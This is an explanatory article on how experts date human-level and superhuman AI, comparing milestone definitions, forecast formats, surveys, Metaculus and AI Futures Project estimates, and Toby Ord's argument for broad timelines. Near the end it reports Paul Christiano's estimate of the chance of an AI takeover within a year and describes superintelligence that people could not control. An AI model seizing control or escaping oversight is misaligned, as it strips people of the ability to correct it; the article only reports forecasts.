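# How experts state timelines for human-level and superhuman AI: probability ranges, single dates and the arguments for each

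## Human-level AI, superhuman AI and the ways to put a date on them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies all publish timelines, and officials and investors plan around them. Each timeline combines a milestone, which is what AI must do for the forecast to come true, with a statement about dates, which may be a year, a span of years or a set of probabilities. Forecasters vary both parts, often without saying so, so a reader who sees "2032" in one headline and "40% by 2035" in another cannot tell from those figures alone whether the forecasters disagree.

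Most milestones belong to one of two levels. Human-level AI is about as capable as people, and superhuman AI is far better than the best of them. These levels have gained many new names in recent years, but the division dates from the 1960s.

### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to superintelligence

In his monograph *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, finished in 1964, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

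Good had little interest in a machine that merely equalled a person. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building one, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

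In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they perform much worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

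The wording has changed little since. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

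Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because human-level AIs would help to build better ones. Even without new software, the same AI would think twice as fast every 18 months if computer speed doubled at that rate. Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another instead of training each one. A forecaster who expects a gap of months between the two levels can treat them as nearly one event, while one who expects a gap of decades has to date each separately.

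It is still an open question how soon superintelligence would follow fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, simulated AI progress with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of full automation. In others, the acceleration dies down, and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

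### The milestones now in use

Five terms recur in current forecasts. The table gives them roughly from easiest to hardest, though two of the placements need qualifying.

| Term | What AI must do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Most cognitive work, across many fields | People in general; each forecast sets its own exact bar |
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | In recent surveys, every task, unaided, better and more cheaply | Human workers |
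| SAR (superhuman AI researcher) | All of the work of AI research | The world's best human researchers, working without AI |
| TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well | The top human experts in each |
| ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better | The best humans |

AGI is the most loosely defined of the five terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Another definition requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in each of ten mental domains, such as reasoning and memory. A third is based on economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, rather than on skill.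 Forecasters usually call AI that meets this third definition transformative AI. The AI Futures Project now mostly uses narrower terms instead of AGI.

The term HLMI comes from surveys of AI researchers, and its definition has changed. An older definition required machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of researchers in 2022 and 2023, used a much stricter one, which the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Sarma and colleagues place TED-AI above HLMI, which is right for the older definition but doubtful for the newer one, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, whereas TED-AI covers only cognitive work and need not be cheap. Read literally, the HLMI of recent surveys may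 be harder to reach than TED-AI.

SAR is narrower than the rest. An AI company has reached it when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project originally defined SAR mainly by "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A SAR had to bring as much taste to a company's research as a full human staff would if everyone on it were as skilled as its best member, and it also had to handle all the coding. In a later update, *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), the group described the automated coder, a milestone that comes before SAR, as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company will face exactly that choice, but it is easier to picture than a level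 of research taste.

The word "superhuman" overstates the 2025 test, which required a SAR only to match the best researchers. An older version required the equivalent of 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. A SAR might also be poor at law or medicine. It is below TED-AI on the list because its makers could use it to speed up everything else.

To define TED-AI, the group imagines placing a system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

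For ASI the same group requires a gap over the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Its calculation for AI researchers shows what "twice" means. First find what share of human researchers the AI would outperform, imagining an endless supply of them from parallel Earths. Then convert that share into standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. With s for the resulting score, the AI qualifies when

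s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)].

If the best researcher at a company were 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be 9 above it. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that far above the median. The definition is exact, but nobody could check it against actual people, so in practice a judgment that ASI had arrived would rest on a much rougher standard.

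All five terms describe what an AI system can do, but some forecasters predict when it will be widely used or have large effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a capable system first exists, perhaps only inside the company that made it; people use it widely; and it begins to change productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. The gaps between these events can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads far faster than electric motors did. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

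Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds another possible milestone, the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could come well before most people notice any effect.

### Why the order blurs

AI has become superhuman at some tasks while remaining worse than many people at others, so it has not moved through the table's levels one at a time. In his newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians had failed to settle it since 1859, so the proof is superhuman by any ordinary standard. The same issue describes AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing, which many people do competently for a living.

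Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Earlier in 2026, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quoted a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the best models solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems". A jagged system can pass part of the test for ASI while failing part of the test for AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may never develop even, general competence. Human level would then be more an average of very unequal abilities than a point AI reaches as it improves.

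Some people think AGI is already here. *Well, That Happened Fast*, by the newsletter writer treeofwoe, quotes a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and on that basis concludes that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved".

In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and not a single threshold. Huang had been more specific in an earlier interview described by R&D World, where his standard for AGI was an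 AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

Others look at the same systems and flatly disagree. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's AI is "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Part of the disagreement is clearly about which standard to use, since almost nobody who requires AI to create a rival to Nvidia would accept a billion-dollar app instead. But different standards can't explain all of it, because Mitchell and the *Nature* commentators seem to have a similar one in mind and reach opposite conclusions.

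Formal tests don't always help either. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It is a matter of judgment which figure counts as the model's ability.

Writers also attach the labels to different milestones. The main chart in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, an AI equal to the top experts in everything cognitive. In November 2026, thezvi applied "superintelligence" to both SAR and TED-AI. A reader who compares their dates by label alone will therefore compare dates for different milestones.

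In his essay for Forethought, Ord disagrees with people who conclude that the terms are useless, and he explains why with an analogy. Some hikers see a mountain that rises through the clouds, and they talk about how it would feel to stand inside a cloud or look down on one. Hours later they notice a faint haze, but it is unclear whether they are in the cloud yet. The mist gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, then begins to thin. No single step takes them into the cloud or out of it, yet at some point they are certainly inside it and later they are certainly above it.

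Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see from the ground, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. The hikers expected poor visibility in the cloud, so they roped themselves together, and they packed cameras for the view from the top. Both ideas helped them plan their route from the ground, but are much less useful in the haze at the cloud's edges. Ord thinks AI is now at the lower edge. He would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* commentators do, but he accepts that whether AI has reached it is now debatable.

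The cloud comparison seems right for planning, and it explains why a term can become less useful just as the event comes near. It fits AI's uneven abilities less well, because hikers climb through a cloud together, while AI is already clearly past the threshold in mathematics but, if Mowshowitz is right, still at the stage in prose where it is unclear whether it has crossed it. The comparison also doesn't help anyone decide whether a forecast came true. Forecasting websites have to decide this, so they replace AGI with a list of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues note that this narrows the target and probably makes the sites' dates earlier. Ord proposes forecasting effects instead. His threshold is AI that brings civilizational change, for example by doubling the world's rate of technological progress or leaving half of all people permanently unemployable.

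### Four ways to state the date

After choosing a milestone, a forecaster must also choose how to state the date. Four forms are common. To illustrate all four, suppose that at the end of 2026 one forecaster holds the following beliefs about when TED-AI will arrive.

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
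| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2031 | 9% | 34% |
| 2032–2034 | 16% | 50% |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

The whole table is a *probability distribution*, which gives the likelihood of each possible arrival date. It is the fullest of the four forms, and she can derive the other three from it. Published distributions are usually curves, plotted from either the middle column (a hump) or the right-hand column (a line that climbs towards 100%).

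She could instead give a *probability by a fixed date*, which is one entry from the right-hand column: "There is a 25% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030." Good stated his forecast this way in the 1960s, when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Bostrom also came to state a probability by a date, after a misunderstanding. The abstract of his paper presented "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would come in the first third of the twenty-first century, and someone who read only the abstract could easily have overestimated how likely he thought this was. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

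A third form is the *range*: "TED-AI will arrive between 2029 and 2060." Her table puts 80% of the probability in those years, 10% before them and 10% after, so this is an 80% interval. She could equally well have chosen a 50% or a 95% interval.

Many published ranges have no percentage attached. CBS News, for example, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, but gives no probability for it. Other ranges show which dates follow from different assumptions, not how likely those dates are. Bostrom calculated in 1997 that supercomputers would match the human brain's processing power between 2004 and 2008 using a low estimate of that power, and between 2015 and 2024 using a high one. The two years in each range come from different assumptions about how fast computers improve, and Bostrom gave no odds for either.

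The shortest form is a *single year*, such as "TED-AI will arrive in 2031." Here the forecaster has given her mode, the year she considers most likely. (The later periods in the table have larger totals only because they are longer; no single year in them reaches 9%.) She could equally have given her median, 2034, the date by which she thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. Either year fairly summarizes her beliefs, but a reader who sees only the year can't tell which one she means.

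A median is also a probability by a fixed date, with the probability set at 50%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has held since 2001 that human-level AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project, so his median is 2028. The mean is less useful because anyone who allows some chance that the event never happens has no finite mean date to report.

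The mode and the median differ because the distribution is right-skewed, with an early peak and a long tail of late dates. Her 10% point is six years before the median, and her 90% point is twenty-six years after it. This shape is natural for the subject, since AI that does not yet exist can't arrive before today, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. Ord's essay for Forethought compares the distributions that three well-known forecasters gave in 2023 for the automation of remote work. Their medians were very different, but all three curves had this shape, stretched by different amounts.

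Any of the four forms can also be conditional. According to thezvi, the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies held back development, a later arrival would not count against the forecast.

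## What surveys, panels and forecasting groups give for each milestone

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked experts when human-level AI will arrive, and recent surveys also collect probabilities. Researchers have collected far fewer dates for superintelligence. Most surveys cover only how soon it would follow human-level AI or how likely a sudden leap would be, and some leave it out. The dates that do exist come mainly from a few specialists who forecast each step between today's AI and superintelligence and now expect those steps to be close together.

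### Dates for human-level AI

Early polls asked respondents only for a span of years, not how confident they were in it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to show intelligence at an adult human level. The most popular answer, chosen by 25%, was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never".

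In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and asked for probabilities: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They contacted 549 people, and 170 replied. The response rate was 65% among the AGI attendees, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers. As a result, people committed to building general AI supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so their views weigh heavily in the combined figures.

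The survey used HLMI in its older, looser sense, which covers most human professions, not all. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because "human-level intelligence" put some people off, and because an established label such as AGI would have associated the survey with one camp. They later thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

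Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, and could pick any year up to 5000, or "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The means were much later (2036, 2081 and 2183), because a single answer in the far future raises a mean far more than a median.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these figures. That makes little difference to the 10% and 50% dates, but 16.5% of respondents thought the chance would never reach 90%. If Müller and Bostrom had counted those answers as later than any date, the 90% date would probably have been later than 2075.

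In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of recently published AI researchers about the stricter version of HLMI, which covers every task. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. Individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away.

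Grace and colleagues also asked about AI that could do an AI researcher's job, and the median respondent gave that only a 5% chance by 2033 and 10% by 2043. These answers are hard to reconcile with the survey's forecast of 2047 for AI that can do every task, though the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. They are still the survey's closest equivalent to a forecast for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and they are far lower than the SAR forecasts that specialists made in 2026.

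The best recent source on expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For this round the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

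- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming agreement, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance before 2100 at 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

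It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between the last two rows puts the 50% point at about 2057. This is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, but a seven-year gap is still too large to ignore.

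It is also unclear how capable the AI had to be. In a footnote, the institute says panelists were asked for the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI could outperform 90% of professionals well before it outperformed the best one, so a panelist who applied the footnote's standard should have given a later year.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. About 1,900 people have forecast when the first "general AI system" will be publicly announced. Their combined median is November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, the median is September 2027, with a 25% chance by September 2026 and a 75% chance by November 2029.

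The forecast date for general AI shifted during 2026, so the exact month is unreliable. 80,000 Hours reports a February median of 2033. On September 4, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog recorded a date of February 2033.

80,000 Hours also criticizes the four tests that define general AI on Metaculus. They include robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that can do most remote work might still fail. An AI might also pass without being able to do most remote jobs, because none of the tests requires it to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048. The forecasting group Samotsvety, which had followed AI much more closely, used it in 2023 and gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

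### The questions about superintelligence

For superintelligence, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then to give the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

The groups disagreed far more about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI than about when HLMI would arrive. AGI attendees put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2040, and the most-cited authors by 2050. The median probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 90% among the AGI attendees and 50% among the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, which is a fair summary of the combined figure but not of the most-cited authors' answers.

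Anyone who wants a calendar date from these answers has to combine them, and the result is vague. Suppose that the 75% figure holds whenever HLMI arrives. There is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, so the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least

0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%.

The true figure could be much higher. If HLMI came well before 2040, superintelligence might take more than 30 years to follow and still arrive by 2070. HLMI might also arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly. The survey leaves room for at most a 40% chance of HLMI between 2040 and 2070, since it gives 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and at most three quarters of that could produce superintelligence in time. The upper limit is therefore

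0.5 + (0.4 × 0.75) = 80%.

So the published medians fit any chance from 37.5% to 80%. To narrow this range, Müller and Bostrom would have needed to ask about more points between 2 and 30 years, or to ask for dates.

Grace and colleagues asked separately about an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. 80,000 Hours summarizes the answers as about a 50% chance of one after AI can do every task. This estimate doesn't include a date, so a researcher who expects HLMI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2130 could both give it.

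The Forecasting Research Institute's account of its 2026 round has no forecast for superintelligence, but it does include a question about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, measured on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

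Levels 9 and 10 together get 35%, while the AGI question implies only about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of the gap may arise because the impact figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians. Another possible reason is that many panelists expect AI to matter as much as agriculture before most of the panel would agree that it meets the institute's definition of AGI. Level 10 describes an effect on the world, so a forecast for it is only a rough substitute for a forecast of superintelligence.

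Since 2021, Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. The distribution from 357 forecasters has a median of 28.1 months, with a 25% chance of less than 8.45 months and a 25% chance of more than 117, or nearly ten years. When 320 people had answered and the median was similar, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) gave a 1.2% chance of a gap of about a day or less and a 12.1% chance of a gap of more than 50 years.

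This gap can't reliably be added to the date for weakly general AI. September 2027 plus 28 months is January 2030, which would put superintelligence ten months before Metaculus's median date for general AI.

Probably few of them believe this. Far fewer people answered the question about the gap, and they may expect faster progress than the others. Robotics may also delay general AI, as the site defines it, without delaying superintelligence. And when two quantities both have long tails of high values, the median of their total is usually higher than the sum of their medians, so the combined date should be later than January 2030. How much later depends on whether an early arrival of weakly general AI makes a short gap more likely, which the published figures don't show.

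### Forecasts step by step

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives separate distributions for the automated coder, the milestone before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
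| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people use the same model and most of the same evidence. Their 10% dates for the automated coder fall within five months of each other, but their 90% dates span forty years. They agree that it could come very soon and disagree mainly about how long it might take if it doesn't.

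Kokotajlo and Lifland also published distributions for when TED-AI and ASI will arrive, so they forecast superintelligence in the same form as the other milestones. In August Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance before 2029. A reader who commented on his TED-AI forecast read its median as November 2028, a month before his median for SAR, and asked how that could be. The question is reasonable because an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should be able to do AI research.

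The step-by-step method still relies on a gap between milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead dated TED-AI using his group's model, which runs many simulations that each give a date for the automated coder and a later one for TED-AI. He first adjusted the coder dates to give a 60% chance by January 2030, because the model's 70% seemed overconfident to him. He then drew a maximum gap for each simulation at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. The maximum allows for AI that speeds up the design and production of hardware, which the model omits. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum gap of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model lacks.

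Halstead's distribution for TED-AI is therefore the sum of a distribution for an earlier milestone and a distribution for the delay after it. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could have combined their answers in the same way. But Halstead specified the whole distribution for the delay and did the sum himself, so nobody else has to guess how to combine the two.

Published dates for ASI go out of date quickly. After the group's December 2025 update, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the group's forecast for superintelligence as 2034. The group has revised its forecasts several times since.

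The largest revision came in November 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

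All of the authors now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They reached this through several calculations, which do not agree exactly:

- A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI has automated point to late 2027 if the trend continues.
- Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028, although the authors think these estimates may be too high.
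- When they kept only those simulations in their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a match with a lower estimate for May 2026.

So "probably in 2027" summarizes results ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028. This was a big change for Lifland, whose median for SAR had been around 2030, according to a quote from him in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

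For TED-AI, the November update gives "a 35-65% chance" of arrival before 2028. The date is fixed and the probability is a range, presumably because the authors disagree. The update also mentions a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, but this holds only if improvements in AI software are enough to keep progress accelerating without more hardware.

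A week later, Paul Christiano said in an interview that the chance of superintelligence within one year was "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He described superintelligence as AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

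Christiano gives a probability of superintelligence by a fixed date, November 2027, which does not rely on a forecast for human-level AI. His figure depends heavily on the condition that developers don't slow down. In the same interview, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went at full speed without taking precautions that slowed them down. He evidently thinks a slowdown is possible, so his overall chance of superintelligence within the year must be lower than one in three.

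### How far the pattern holds

The main forecasts are listed here by date. "Lag" means the time from human-level AI, or a weaker version of it, to superintelligence.

| Source | Date | Milestone | Form | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | HLMI (most professions) | Dates at 10%, 50% and 90% | 2022, 2040, 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Superintelligence | Chance within a given lag | 10% in 2 years, 75% in 30 years |
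| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI (every task) | Dates at 25% and 50% | Early 2030s, 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Intelligence explosion | Chance, given HLMI | About 50% |
| The Independent, on the AI Futures Project | December 2025 | ASI | Single year | 2034 (since revised) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | Chance before 2100, then dates at 25%, 50% and 75% if it happens | 80%; 2039, 2050, 2065 |
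| Metaculus | 2026 | General AI | Dates at 25%, 50% and 75% | March 2028, November 2030, October 2036 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Superintelligence | Lag at 25%, 50% and 75% | 8, 28 and 117 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Most likely year, if no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | Chance by a fixed date, if no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
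| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Chance by a fixed date, if no slowdown | About one in three within a year |

The surveys, the panel and Metaculus all give at least two points on a distribution of dates for human-level AI, and none gives a calendar date for superintelligence. There is at least one older exception, an informal 2007 survey mentioned by Müller and Bostrom, in which Bruce Klein of the AI company Novamente asked when AI might exceed the human level.

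The pattern is much weaker among specialists. Kokotajlo and Lifland give full probability distributions for ASI, and Christiano gives a probability by a specific date. Zvi writes that when people talk about timelines now, they typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence. That may be true of the people he writes about, who follow AI very closely, but the large surveys do not yet reflect this usage.

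Forecasts for superintelligence are distinctive because most sources measure the time to it from human-level AI, not from today. Forecasts for both levels can be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI are conditional on its arrival before 2100, and Müller and Bostrom's dates for HLMI are conditional on no great disruption to science. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its members had not agreed on whether they were assuming this.

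Asking about the lag separates a researcher's view of whether and when HLMI will arrive from their view of how quickly superintelligence would follow. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can't say much about the date of superintelligence, but can still have a view on the lag. If the question asked only for the date of superintelligence, two people could both answer 2060 even though one expected HLMI in 2058 followed by a sudden leap and the other expected HLMI in 2030 followed by three decades of slow improvement.

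Differing definitions make the pattern even less clear. The institute's AGI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every office job, which no human could do, and TED-AI would match the best expert in every cognitive field. Müller and Bostrom's respondents might well have placed such systems closer to superintelligence than to HLMI, which only had to equal a typical worker in most professions. So some of the dates forecasters now give for "human-level" AI refer to systems that were nearly superhuman by the standards of 2013.

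In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli treats the November forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, although the AI Futures Project reserves that word for a much higher level of capability. He thinks superintelligence that soon is unlikely. His first objection is that METR's evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research helps predict when SAR will arrive, but not how long the step from SAR to TED-AI will take.

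People with long timelines usually expect that step to be slow because AI companies would have to collect data in many fields outside AI research. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not claim to have settled the question. Someone who holds this view could accept all of METR's findings and move their date for SAR several years earlier, but barely change their date for superintelligence.

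## The case for giving a range or a full distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among informed people should affect the form of everyone's forecast. He advises readers to stop choosing between "short" and "long" timelines and to hold wide ones, with some probability on the next few years and some on dates many decades away. Such disagreement was still visible in November 2026, when Karthik Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project drew very different conclusions from the same evidence about how soon TED-AI could arrive.

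### Why Ord thinks a narrow forecast is hard to justify

Ord starts by pointing out that informed people disagree widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Ord does not think either side is stubborn, because both have moved their dates earlier as evidence came in, though they still disagree. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, which would have counted as short before ChatGPT.

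Someone who gives a narrow range, say 2027 to 2030, must believe that almost everyone with a date outside it is mistaken. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each is closer to the truth only about half the time, so neither has good reason to be nearly certain. The people in this dispute also come from different fields, and Ord doubts that any one person can judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they use.

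He then argues that most of these people are unsure themselves. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. The three 2023 curves for remote work, from Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, overlap a great deal despite their different medians. Anyone who is sure that AI will come by 2030 is therefore more confident than most well-known forecasters with short timelines.

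Ord suggests that a reader could reasonably mix the three forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each year. If one forecaster gave a 50% chance by some date, another 30% and the third 10%, the mixture would give 30%. A mixture is wide because the forecaster with the shortest timeline supplies most of its early probability and the one with the longest supplies most of its late tail. Ord's own distribution is for transformative AI, the level at which he expects civilizational change. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

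The argument from disagreement has two weaknesses. It assumes that the people who disagree are equally well informed, and someone who has spent years modelling AI progress may reasonably doubt this. Amodei and Erdil were also predicting dates for different milestones, which explains some of the gap between their dates. The argument from each forecaster's own uncertainty avoids both problems, because each curve comes from one person and describes one milestone.

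In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave another, more direct reason for a wide range. He pointed out that even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend in time horizons would not give a date for AGI. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit the same uncertainty about the automated coder, and add that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough.

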